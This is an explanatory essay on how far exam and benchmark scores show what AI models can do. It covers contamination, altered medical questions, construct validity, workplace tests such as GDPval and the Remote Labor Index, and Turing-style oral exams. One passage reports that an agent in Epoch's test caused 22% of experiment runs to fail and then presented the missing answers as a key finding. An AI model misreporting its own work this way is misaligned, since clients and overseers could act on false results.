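None of this shows that the models are worse than people at anything in the Spanish exams. The exams contained no question that at least 80% of people got right but most configurations got wrong. The simulation predicted this too, so it isn't evidence that people and models are alike, but the exams contain no example of models failing at something people find easy. Anyone looking for one would have to try tasks so easy for a trained person that no examiner would set them.

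The models' mistakes also looked fairly similar to people's. On the 147 questions where the most popular human answer was wrong (a different set from the earlier one, though they share 77 questions), people were right 24% of the time and the models 80%. On the rest, the models were right 96% of the time. When a model was wrong, 64% of the time it chose the wrong option most popular with people, compared with the 65% expected if models chose among the wrong options in the same proportions as people.

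### Had the models seen the questions?

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Like a person who saw the exam in advance, a model may then answer these questions from memory, so its score may not show how well it can answer others.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a striking example in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published soon after GPT-4's launch in 2023. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Horace He had noticed that on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, the chance that all ten successes would fall among the older problems is

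1 / C(20, 10) = 1 / 184,756

When Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different times in 2021, GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. Greater difficulty is very unlikely to explain this, because the problems would have had to become harder suddenly that week. GPT-4 could also produce a link to a problem's contest from the problem's title alone, without internet access.

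Developers can search the training data for the test questions, but such searches are easy to get wrong. OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each question, ignoring spaces and symbols, and looked for exact matches. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this would miss a copy with different names and numbers. Outsiders without access to the training data can't run such a search, but they can use an exam that is newer than the model or questions that were never public. Sánchez Salido, Ghajari and colleagues used a private collection of Spanish undergraduate exams in *To What Extent Is LLM Performance on Multiple-Choice Questions Driven by Data Leakage?*

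Scores on newer exams have not collapsed the way GPT-4's did on Codeforces. OpenAI and Anthropic released the models in the Spanish study in late 2025, and the exams took place in January 2026, so the models could hardly have memorised those papers, yet they scored up to 94.8%. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports overall scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for four reasoning models on Japan's medical licensing exams of 2019 and 2025. The lowest-scoring model got about 35 of the 793 questions wrong. Even if all its mistakes were in the 2025 exam, and that exam supplied half the questions, it would have got about 91% of that exam right. Having been trained on the 2019 exam therefore can't explain the high scores, but the models came out some months after the 2025 exam and may have been trained on that too.

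GPT-4's bar exam result, its most famous score, probably did not come from memorised questions. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that OpenAI seemed to have used a new exam for it, but publicly available exam papers for most of the other tests.

A new exam doesn't rule out every kind of contamination, because examiners return to the same diseases and legal rules year after year. A new question may differ from an old one only in the patient's age. For this reason, García-Hidalgo and colleagues say that the date of their exams doesn't exclude earlier exposure to similar content. It therefore matters how well a model can answer questions that differ substantially from those it has seen.

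### Changing the questions

One way to check whether a score means the same for both is to alter a question so that a person who understood the original would have little trouble with the new version. Narayanan and Kapoor described an early case in which Melanie Mitchell changed some details of an MBA exam question and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader replied that GPT-4 answered the same altered question correctly every time.

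*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposes a more systematic change to multiple-choice tests, which is to replace the right option with "none of the other answers". A model that only remembers which words go with the question can no longer find them among the options, while one that works out the answer should see that it's missing.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, and replaced the correct answer to each with "none of the other answers". In one question, the replaced answer was that the patient needed only reassurance. A clinician checked that the new option was correct, and 68 questions passed. The researchers then asked six models to reason step by step through both versions of these questions.

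| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The altered question is harder than the original, so the drop is weaker evidence of pattern matching than Bedi and colleagues suggest. They argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, but on the original a candidate only has to find the best of four options, even if they're unsure about all of them. On the altered one they have to reject three options outright, and small chances of error add up, as they did in the combined questions on the Japanese bar exam. Someone who correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, independently, will reject all three only about 73% of the time. Doctors would presumably lose marks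 too, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test any, so we can't tell how much of the drop is peculiar to machines.

Even so, a fall from 81% to 43% is large. The two reasoning models lost 9 and 16 percentage points, and the others lost between 26 and 38. If the altered questions were just harder for everyone by a fixed amount, models with similar original scores should have lost similar amounts. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and one of the ordinary models both began at 93%, and the ordinary one fell to 59%. The models that lost more were probably relying much more on how the right answer looked.

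All six models are now old, and the trend among them suggests that newer reasoning models would lose less. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) repeats the substitution on a far larger scale, as part of a set of more than 38,000 questions, and adds other changes. When a question offers options like "answers C and D are correct", the researchers have the model select all the correct answers instead. They also remove the options from questions that make sense without them. This last change seems the most useful, because a doctor seeing a patient isn't given four possible diagnoses to choose from. But it brings back the problem of grading, and the researchers use another language model for that.

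Surface clues in the options might also help a model that knows little medicine. In the Spanish exams, always picking the longest option would have scored 34.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. This flaw is far too small to produce scores above 90%, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that the models relied on it.

### The wrong question

Narayanan and Kapoor thought contamination was the lesser problem. They argued that professional exams test a machine for the wrong thing even when it has never seen the questions. A lawyer doesn't spend the day answering bar exam questions, and the exam overemphasises subject knowledge because practical skills are much harder to test in a standard way. Language models are best at knowledge, so an overemphasis that is a slight problem when testing people becomes a serious one when testing a model.

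They added that memorisation is a matter of degree. A model has read so many exam questions that it will have seen something close to nearly any new one, so it can answer with shallower reasoning than a student needs. Two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a day's work in a law firm. A model could therefore generalise well from old exams to new ones but not to the job.

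In *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter (2025) makes a related complaint about AI testing as a whole. He cites a review of AI in law by Kapoor and others, which found that the abilities that would matter most to legal work are also the hardest to measure. Researchers test the abilities that are easy to mark, and developers then improve those.

The likelihood ratio shows how serious this could be. Suppose that 90% of the AI systems good enough for legal practice would pass the bar exam, but that 80% of those that aren't good enough would pass too, because they know the law and lack something else. The ratio is then

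0.90 / 0.80 ≈ 1.1

and someone who started with even odds would move only to about 53%. (A fail would tell them more, since it would halve the odds.) These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. But the second number is surely higher for language models than for people, since a person rarely learns that much law without picking up the rest.

The objection about shallow reasoning is weaker now. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about GPT-4, which did very poorly on new programming problems. Reasoning models have since passed new exams, and their scores fell less when Bedi and colleagues changed the answer options. The objection about extrapolation applies however well models reason, because even a perfect score on an exam that leaves out half of a job doesn't measure how well a model would do that half.

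Narayanan and Kapoor recommended testing models on real professional tasks, and above all studying professionals who use AI tools in their work.

### Judging machines by human standards

Some objections to machine scores would also invalidate human scores. Human candidates memorise past papers, and companies sell them practice questions designed to resemble the real ones as closely as possible. People don't call a student's score contaminated because an exam question resembled one in a revision book. Reordering the facts in a question can confuse a person too. Anyone who tests a model with altered medical questions should give the same questions to some doctors before concluding that the model doesn't understand medicine.

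Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can learn very little from exam results about how models will do at real work, because models solve problems differently from people. This difference is a good reason not to assume that a model that does well on an exam will also do well at work, but it isn't evidence that the model will do badly.

Judging models by human standards can also make them look better or worse than they are, because it determines what gets tested. A LessWrong post on measuring AI with human benchmarks gives the example of a language model predicting each word of "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People would test the model on the word that comes next, because they see the name of a country as knowledge. In training, though, the model got just as much credit for predicting "capital" after "the". GPT-2, a model from 2019, was already better than people at predicting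 words in general, but did poorly at most things people would think of testing. Exams written for people sample only the small part of a model's behaviour that people find interesting, so they may miss strengths and weaknesses outside it.

The comparison with human failings has limits. A revision book contains perhaps a few thousand questions, and a student who has worked through it still has to apply general principles to most new cases. A language model may have seen far more questions than any student could read in a lifetime. Professions also have long experience of how people fail, and use supervision and second opinions to catch their mistakes. These safeguards may not catch a model's mistakes if it fails in unfamiliar ways. A model's misconception can also affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

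### Using many scores together

Another reply to the critics is that nobody needs to rely on one exam. A model that does well in medicine usually also does well in law, finance and mathematics. Psychologists explain a similar pattern in people by a common factor, a general ability that raises scores on many tests. If models have one too, contamination or bad questions in one exam would matter less, and a set of scores could support a broader claim than any single score.

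Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that applying the standard statistical methods to benchmark results produces a dominant common factor, but that this factor seems largely to be a proxy for model size. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 12, scores in reading, drawing and long jump would rise together because older children are better at all three, and a careless analyst might mistake the effect of age for a general talent.

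Kearns responds by including each system's size in the statistical model. Size partly determines a system's capabilities, and those capabilities determine its scores, apart from measurement error. When this model was fitted to results from a large public leaderboard, the dominant factor no longer appeared. The model also predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as systems grow. The scores therefore seem to reflect something more general than success on particular questions. But none of the data came from work with clients, so a capability that predicts other benchmark scores may not predict how well a system handles a client.

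Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks researchers should define an ability before measuring it. He finds Kane's approach helpful for checking conclusions drawn from a score, but says it offers little guidance on what a complex ability such as reasoning is. A rival account, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires the ability to exist inside the test taker and to cause the score. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because researchers have so far traced mainly narrow behaviours, such as addition, to particular mechanisms inside them.

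Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other abilities and with things one can observe. In people, for instance, reasoning should go together with working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) and should be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. On this view, a researcher who claims to have measured reasoning in language models should check whether the scores of many models show the same pattern. Two separate tests of the same task should also agree.

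Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the tests are flawed or abilities are related differently in models than in people, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since the people who make AI benchmarks have only begun to check them as carefully as psychologists check theirs. He starts from a theory of how abilities are related in people, partly because people who hear that a model can "reason" will assume it has a good human reasoner's other abilities. If that theory turns out not to fit models, the word "reason" will mislead people even when the score is accurate.

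The same method could test a professional exam. To find out whether the bar exam measures legal competence in machines, a researcher could give it to 30 models of different sizes and have practising lawyers grade each model's client letters and contract drafts without knowing which model wrote them. If exam scores predicted the lawyers' grades even among models of similar size, there would be some direct evidence for inferring a model's competence in practice from its exam score. Freiesleben's example is a company that chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. The company should first check that models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better.

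## Do exam scores predict how well AI does professional work?

Researchers can find out whether high exam scores go with good work only if they measure the work too. Some have given the same models both exam questions and a realistic job, and others have measured only the job. In most of these studies, the models did far worse at the job than one would expect from their exam results. The gap has shrunk quickly, though, and it is small on tasks where all the information the model needs has already been written down.

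### Sick people and chatbots

The clearest test comes from a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill, such as a young man who gets a sudden, terrible headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

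When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, on average. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's.

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of the 30 they examined closely, the user's first message left out part of what the scenario said. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Still, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, usually along with other conditions, and many users picked the wrong one or none. So about as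 many correct answers were lost after the model had given them as were lost while the user was describing the problem.

An exam question avoids both losses, because the examiner has already decided which symptoms matter and nobody has to act on the answer. Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions didn't predict how people would do with a model, and neither did conversations in which a second language model played the patient. Developers are tempted to rely on simulated patients because they are much cheaper than real ones.

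All three models are old now. A newer one might ask when the headache began before suggesting anything, which could prevent some of the failures. But someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out, because higher exam scores alone wouldn't show whether it did.

A model can also do well on its own without helping the doctors who use it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources had a median of 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

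*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result from working clinics. It compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o and others didn't. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study.

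GPT-4o was also one of the models that had failed to help the British public. In Nairobi it worked in the background, reading the clinician's notes and raising an alert when something looked wrong. The clinician had already examined the patient and written down what mattered, and had the training to judge whether the alert made sense. The model's knowledge was probably much the same in both studies, and no one could have predicted from its exam score which one would go well.

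### Freelance projects

Outside medicine, the most demanding test of whole pieces of work is probably the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025. It contains 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis, taking about 29 hours on average (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent (a language model that can use software and carry out many steps by itself) gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work.

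Human evaluators then compare the result with the freelancer's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The index's main figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. There is no partial credit, so an animation that is fine except for a missing final scene fails.

The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. GPT-5 passed 1.7%, although it scored 94.3% on a mock exam for the second level of the CFA, a finance qualification.

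That contrast is weaker evidence against exam scores than it seems, because the CFA exam wasn't designed to test animation. Many projects on the index involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, which language models had little practice with in 2025. A fairer comparison would use financial work. Still, Mazeika and colleagues found many failures unrelated to unfamiliar media. Evaluators faulted nearly half of the unsuccessful deliverables for poor quality and over a third for being incomplete, and some files were empty or wouldn't open.

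In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21%. The best result had risen from almost nothing to about two projects in five in 13 months, so a conclusion drawn in 2025 that exam-passing models couldn't do real work would have been out of date about a year later.

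The index also leaves out some of the harder parts of freelancing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, so an agent could pass all 240 projects without ever having to persuade a client to drop a bad idea.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reported much more favourable results in the same month. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. In one task, described in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model must act as a police firearms training coordinator and write a report for the chief on buying new rifles.

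The tasks would take an expert about four to seven hours, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. Other experts did the same tasks as the models. A third group, who didn't know which results came from the models, spent about an hour on each comparison and judged which result was better or whether the two were equally good.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on that test than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

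In October 2025, models were nearly level with experts on GDPval but failed 97% of the projects on another test of professional work. Those projects were longer and involved more video and design, but the instructions probably matter too. A GDPval task comes with a brief, the reference files and clear requirements. According to Transformer, models did well when everything was laid out like this, and less well in occupations that depend on working out what a client wants but hasn't said. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their work, as one would expect if working out the context is a large part of the difficulty.

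A GDPval task falls between an exam and a job. The model has to produce useful work rather than choose from a list of answers, but an expert has already defined the problem. The professors who preferred AI answers on contract law were also judging responses to well-formed questions.

When models lost on GDPval, it was usually because of poor formatting or a missed instruction, and less often because of factual errors. One Useful Thing predicted from this that models would soon win, since developers were quickly improving formatting and instruction-following, and later scores support that prediction.

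### Job tasks from Berkeley

Blind grading by experts is slow and expensive. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, tried to do without it. The project asked over 250 experts to submit work they had already completed, often over days or weeks, and turned it into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The team rejected tasks that were too small, such as applying a colour filter to a video. Moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race does count, because the agent has to cut out the cheetah, track its movement and match the colours.

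Each agent works on a virtual computer with the input files and the software a professional would use. It can type commands, write code, and use the mouse. When it finishes, a program compares its output with the expert's, which the agent cannot see. On many tasks, the work gets no marks unless it meets a set condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been.

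The strongest combination in June 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, the company's coding agent. It fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. The results for each difficulty level show how much of the remaining work was nearly right:

| Level | Tasks | Fully completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

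On the hardest level, no system completed more than 2.6% of the tasks, or one in 38. Sun and colleagues chose these tasks for their difficulty, and most agents completed none of them. The middle level is more informative about work in general because they chose its tasks to include every field.

The same GPT-5.5 agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an older set of tasks done by typing commands, but it completed 23.3% of the Berkeley tasks that need no Windows software. So even a good score on a practical test can be a poor guide to how well a model will do longer work of a similar kind.

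Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and concluded that it lacked knowledge of the field more than the ability to carry out a plan. In about three-quarters of the failures, it had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong approach. A model can know a field's textbooks well enough to pass its exams without knowing how professionals in the field usually work. An agent that lacks this practical knowledge tends to write a quick script for a job that a professional would do in specialised software.

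Newer models have improved on these tasks too. According to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2. These average scores include partial credit, so we can't tell from the differences how many more tasks were done well enough for a client to use the work without changes.

### One employer's own work

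Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its own staff do. In the first round, from October 2026, six models tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no help.

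The graders used the standards they apply to employees, broken down into a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had handed it in. Somebody still has to find the faults in a report that is two-thirds right, which can take much of the time needed to write it.

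In the second round in November, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, with Astra again scoring 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of an outside contractor when they analysed a data centre.

However, before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch removes every task that a model masters, the models will fail all the remaining tasks, no matter how much of the job they have taken over. The failures are still real, but "no model met the standard on any task" understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

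### What the exam question leaves out

These studies suggest some reasons why a model can know a subject and still do the job badly. One is that exam candidates don't have to work out what the problem is. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 simulated tax cases from a company that sells AI training data, includes a case where the agent did have to. Anna, a client, had moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the profit if they have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that she would meet this condition on either date.

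The agent didn't mention that the exclusion would run out. The five-year window ends on the date of the sale, so once Anna has been gone for more than three years, it includes less than two years when she lived there. If the sale happened after August 2027, she could lose the whole exclusion. An exam could easily test this rule, and the agent would probably get the question right. But Anna didn't know to ask about it, and a good accountant would have told her without being asked.

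Another reason is that in professional work the facts are often scattered or missing. An exam question gives the candidate every number they need and rarely any others. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces full of files, so that an agent has to find the material it needs. The Nairobi clinicians gathered the facts for GPT-4o, while Bean's participants did only part of this work.

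Work also goes on for longer than an exam question, so there are more chances to go wrong. Suppose that in each hour of a project there is a 2% chance of a mistake that would spoil the result. The chance of getting through a 29-hour project, the average on the Remote Labor Index, is then

0.98²⁹ ≈ 56%

If the worker notices and repairs half of these mistakes, the chance rises to 0.99²⁹, or about 75%. By the same formula, a success rate of 2.5% corresponds to about a 12% chance of a spoiling mistake each hour, and a success rate of 41.3% to about a 3% chance, so cutting the hourly chance to a quarter can take a model from finishing almost no projects to finishing about two in five. These figures are rough, because the real projects varied a lot in length and mistakes don't arrive at a steady rate.

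Some evidence from inside AI companies suggests that long tasks remain harder in practice than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites OpenAI data on the length of tasks that its employees' AI agents complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to grade them. His data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to hand over, and someone who has learnt that an agent is good at small jobs may never give it a large one.

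Exams barely measure how likely a model is to notice its own mistakes, and current models are sometimes bad at this. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set the limit on their output length too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. The same mistake in an exam would lose a few marks, but a client might have published the finding. Epoch's second round also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits how much they can improve a draft by checking it themselves.

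Most jobs involve dealing with other people, which tests of AI at work mostly leave out. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared the skills that AI agent benchmarks test with those that jobs require, and found too many tasks about getting information and working with computers and too few about interacting with others. The Berkeley tasks, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all end when the agent hands over a file, so they can't show how a model would handle a client who is angry about the file or a colleague who has quietly stopped contributing.

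For many tasks that need only a computer, the remaining gap may be quite small. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, asked it to start a business that would take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers about upcoming public works, and read the agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work one can do on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one part of most people's jobs. He could not have learned from a bar exam or CFA score whether the model could pick a sensible business, and his account does not show whether anybody will pay for the newsletter.

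### Exams and human performance

Before holding this gap against AI, one should ask how well exams predict the work of people. They do so less well than many candidates would like to believe. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, combined decades of research on hiring. Tests of job knowledge had a correlation of about 0.40 with later performance. If both follow bell curves, the probability that the better scorer of two randomly chosen people is also the better worker is

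1/2 + arcsin(0.40) / π ≈ 63%

which is some way above a coin toss, but not far. The correlation was lower still, at 0.33, for tests in which applicants do a sample of the actual work, so a realistic test doesn't automatically predict better.

Licensing exam scores also predict patient outcomes only modestly. In *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attacks and heart failure. Each extra point the doctor had scored on the clinical knowledge part of the US medical licensing exam was associated with a 0.2% lower relative risk of death, so a typical difference between doctors of 20 points was associated with a risk about 4% lower. If 10 in 100 of the lower-scoring doctor's patients died, about 9.6 in 100 of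 the higher-scoring doctor's patients would. Across a country, that small difference per patient would add up to many lives.

The bar exam may predict less. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) compared the bar results of recently admitted lawyers in Nevada with ratings from supervisors, colleagues and judges, and found little relationship. However, everyone in the study had passed, as had the Pennsylvania doctors. Comparing only people who passed makes any exam look less predictive than it is, just as height hardly predicts scoring among professional basketball players.

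So exam scores are a weak guide to which of two qualified people will do better work. The studies of AI at work point to a different problem, which is that a model can pass an exam and still lack ordinary abilities that the exam doesn't test because human candidates are assumed to have them. A lawyer with a middling bar score might be a poor advocate, but would still be expected to avoid basic failures such as delivering an empty file.

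Exam scores have some predictive value across models, because the systems that pass more exams are mostly newer, and newer systems also finish more projects. Scores are less useful for choosing between models that score about the same. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, though some of that gap may be luck because there were so few tasks. But in a legal test where a single invented citation means a score of zero, it was Astra that passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2, according to OpenAI. If a law firm and a research group had both chosen the model with the better benchmark average, one of them could easily have ended up with the wrong model for its work.

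## Which kind of test is better evidence of thinking?

Neither kind of test, as usually run, is strong evidence of thinking. Interrogators in an imitation game can ask about anything and follow up on any answer, but they are trying to decide who seems human, and a witness can seem human without making much sense. Examiners check that the answers make sense, but they write the questions in advance, and a machine may have practised on thousands of similar ones. A better test would combine the game's free questioning with the exam's standard of correctness, and Turing described one in passing in 1950.

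Thinking here means working something out rather than repeating it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates reasoning from memorisation and comprehension because either of those alone can produce a right answer. It defines memorisation as the ability to reproduce previously seen text almost word for word, which usually fails once the wording changes more than a little.

| | Imitation test | Professional exam |
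|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Each interrogator, on the spot | Examiners, in advance |
| Follow-up questions | Yes | Not in a written exam |
| Standard | Likeness to a person | Correctness |
| How a machine that doesn't think might pass | Small talk, the right slang, careless interrogators | Memorised questions, familiar patterns, clues in the answer options |
| How a machine that thinks might fail | It admits to being a machine, refuses to lie or knows too much | It doesn't know the local rules or gets the answer format wrong |

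Failing an exam is usually stronger evidence against machine thinking than failing an imitation test. A machine that reasons well and has read the textbooks should pass most exams, so failing one counts against it. A machine may fail an imitation test only because it truthfully said it was a machine, and The Conversation notes that developers often design chatbots to do this.

### Where the two tests disagree

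GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA at passing for human in San Diego, but it is far better at exams. *Assessing LLMs' Performance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 76.1% on 2,306 questions from the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam, of which ELIZA would have got hardly any right. However, the paper's results for the separate parts of the exam imply an overall score of about 72%.

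GPT-4o may have answered some questions from memory, since they dated from 2017 to 2021 and the researchers took some of them from public question banks. But memory probably doesn't explain the whole score. GPT-4o got about 60% right on basic pharmacology and chemistry, and about 82% on dispensing and checking prescriptions in particular cases. If it could only recall facts, it would presumably have done better on the pharmacology and chemistry than on the cases.

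ELIZA also beat GPT-3.5 in an earlier public Turing test, which the San Diego researchers ran in 2023. Judges took ELIZA for human in 27% of its games and GPT-3.5 in 14%, according to Communications of the ACM's *Beyond Turing*.

The two tests can also reward opposite answers to the same question, such as how long a person has to sue over a broken contract. "No idea, sorry" sounds human and would help a machine in an imitation game, but it would score nothing in a bar exam. A full answer with the exceptions would earn the marks but might reveal that it came from a machine. AI researcher Andrew Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, had to simulate typing errors to fool the judges (Ng, 2026, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*).

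When the two tests disagree about a machine, the exam is usually the better guide to its reasoning, because a candidate has to work with the content of a new problem to get marks on it. A witness in an imitation game can win with vague answers in the right tone. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, although telling a machine to use slang presumably doesn't change its ability to think.

### Turing's oral exam

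Turing described the viva voce, an oral exam, as his game with one player left out. In his example, the questions about the sonnet get harder. The witness says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and the interrogator asks whether Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of a Dickens novel, reminds the witness of Christmas. "In a way," the witness replies. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, rather than a special one like Christmas.

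The interrogator uses the witness's own answers to raise an objection, and the witness meets it by drawing a distinction. Turing was answering the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine might signal feelings artificially by "an easy contrivance". Turing took that phrase to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. He doubted that Jefferson would apply the phrase to a machine that could keep up a conversation like this one.

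Leaving out the human player also means that the machine no longer has to pretend to be human. If the examiner judges only whether the answers are good, the machine can admit that it is a computer and add correctly at full speed. An adversarial oral exam, in which the examiner looks for the limits of the candidate's understanding, would therefore avoid the main false failures of the imitation game and be much harder to pass from memory than a written exam.

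Rewording exam questions is a simple way to test whether a machine has only memorised them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GPT-4o got 58.8% right in the original wording, 67.7% when the questions were paraphrased and 59.4% when they referred to their subjects indirectly. If it had only memorised the questions, it should have done worse on the new versions. But it could still have learnt the facts by rote, and an examiner would need to ask it to explain its answers to find out.

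Oral exams have their own problems, most obviously cost. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, value them for students because an examiner can ask for reasons and clear up ambiguous answers, but note that they scale poorly. They built an AI examiner made up of two programs. One talks to the student and is given only the next question to ask. The other has no contact with the student. It is given the grading criteria, keeps score and decides when to follow up. Challen and Zilles split the work this way to make the interviewer less likely to give away the answers. After reviewing trial conversations with simulated students, they found they also had to make sure the grading credited only ideas the student had contributed.

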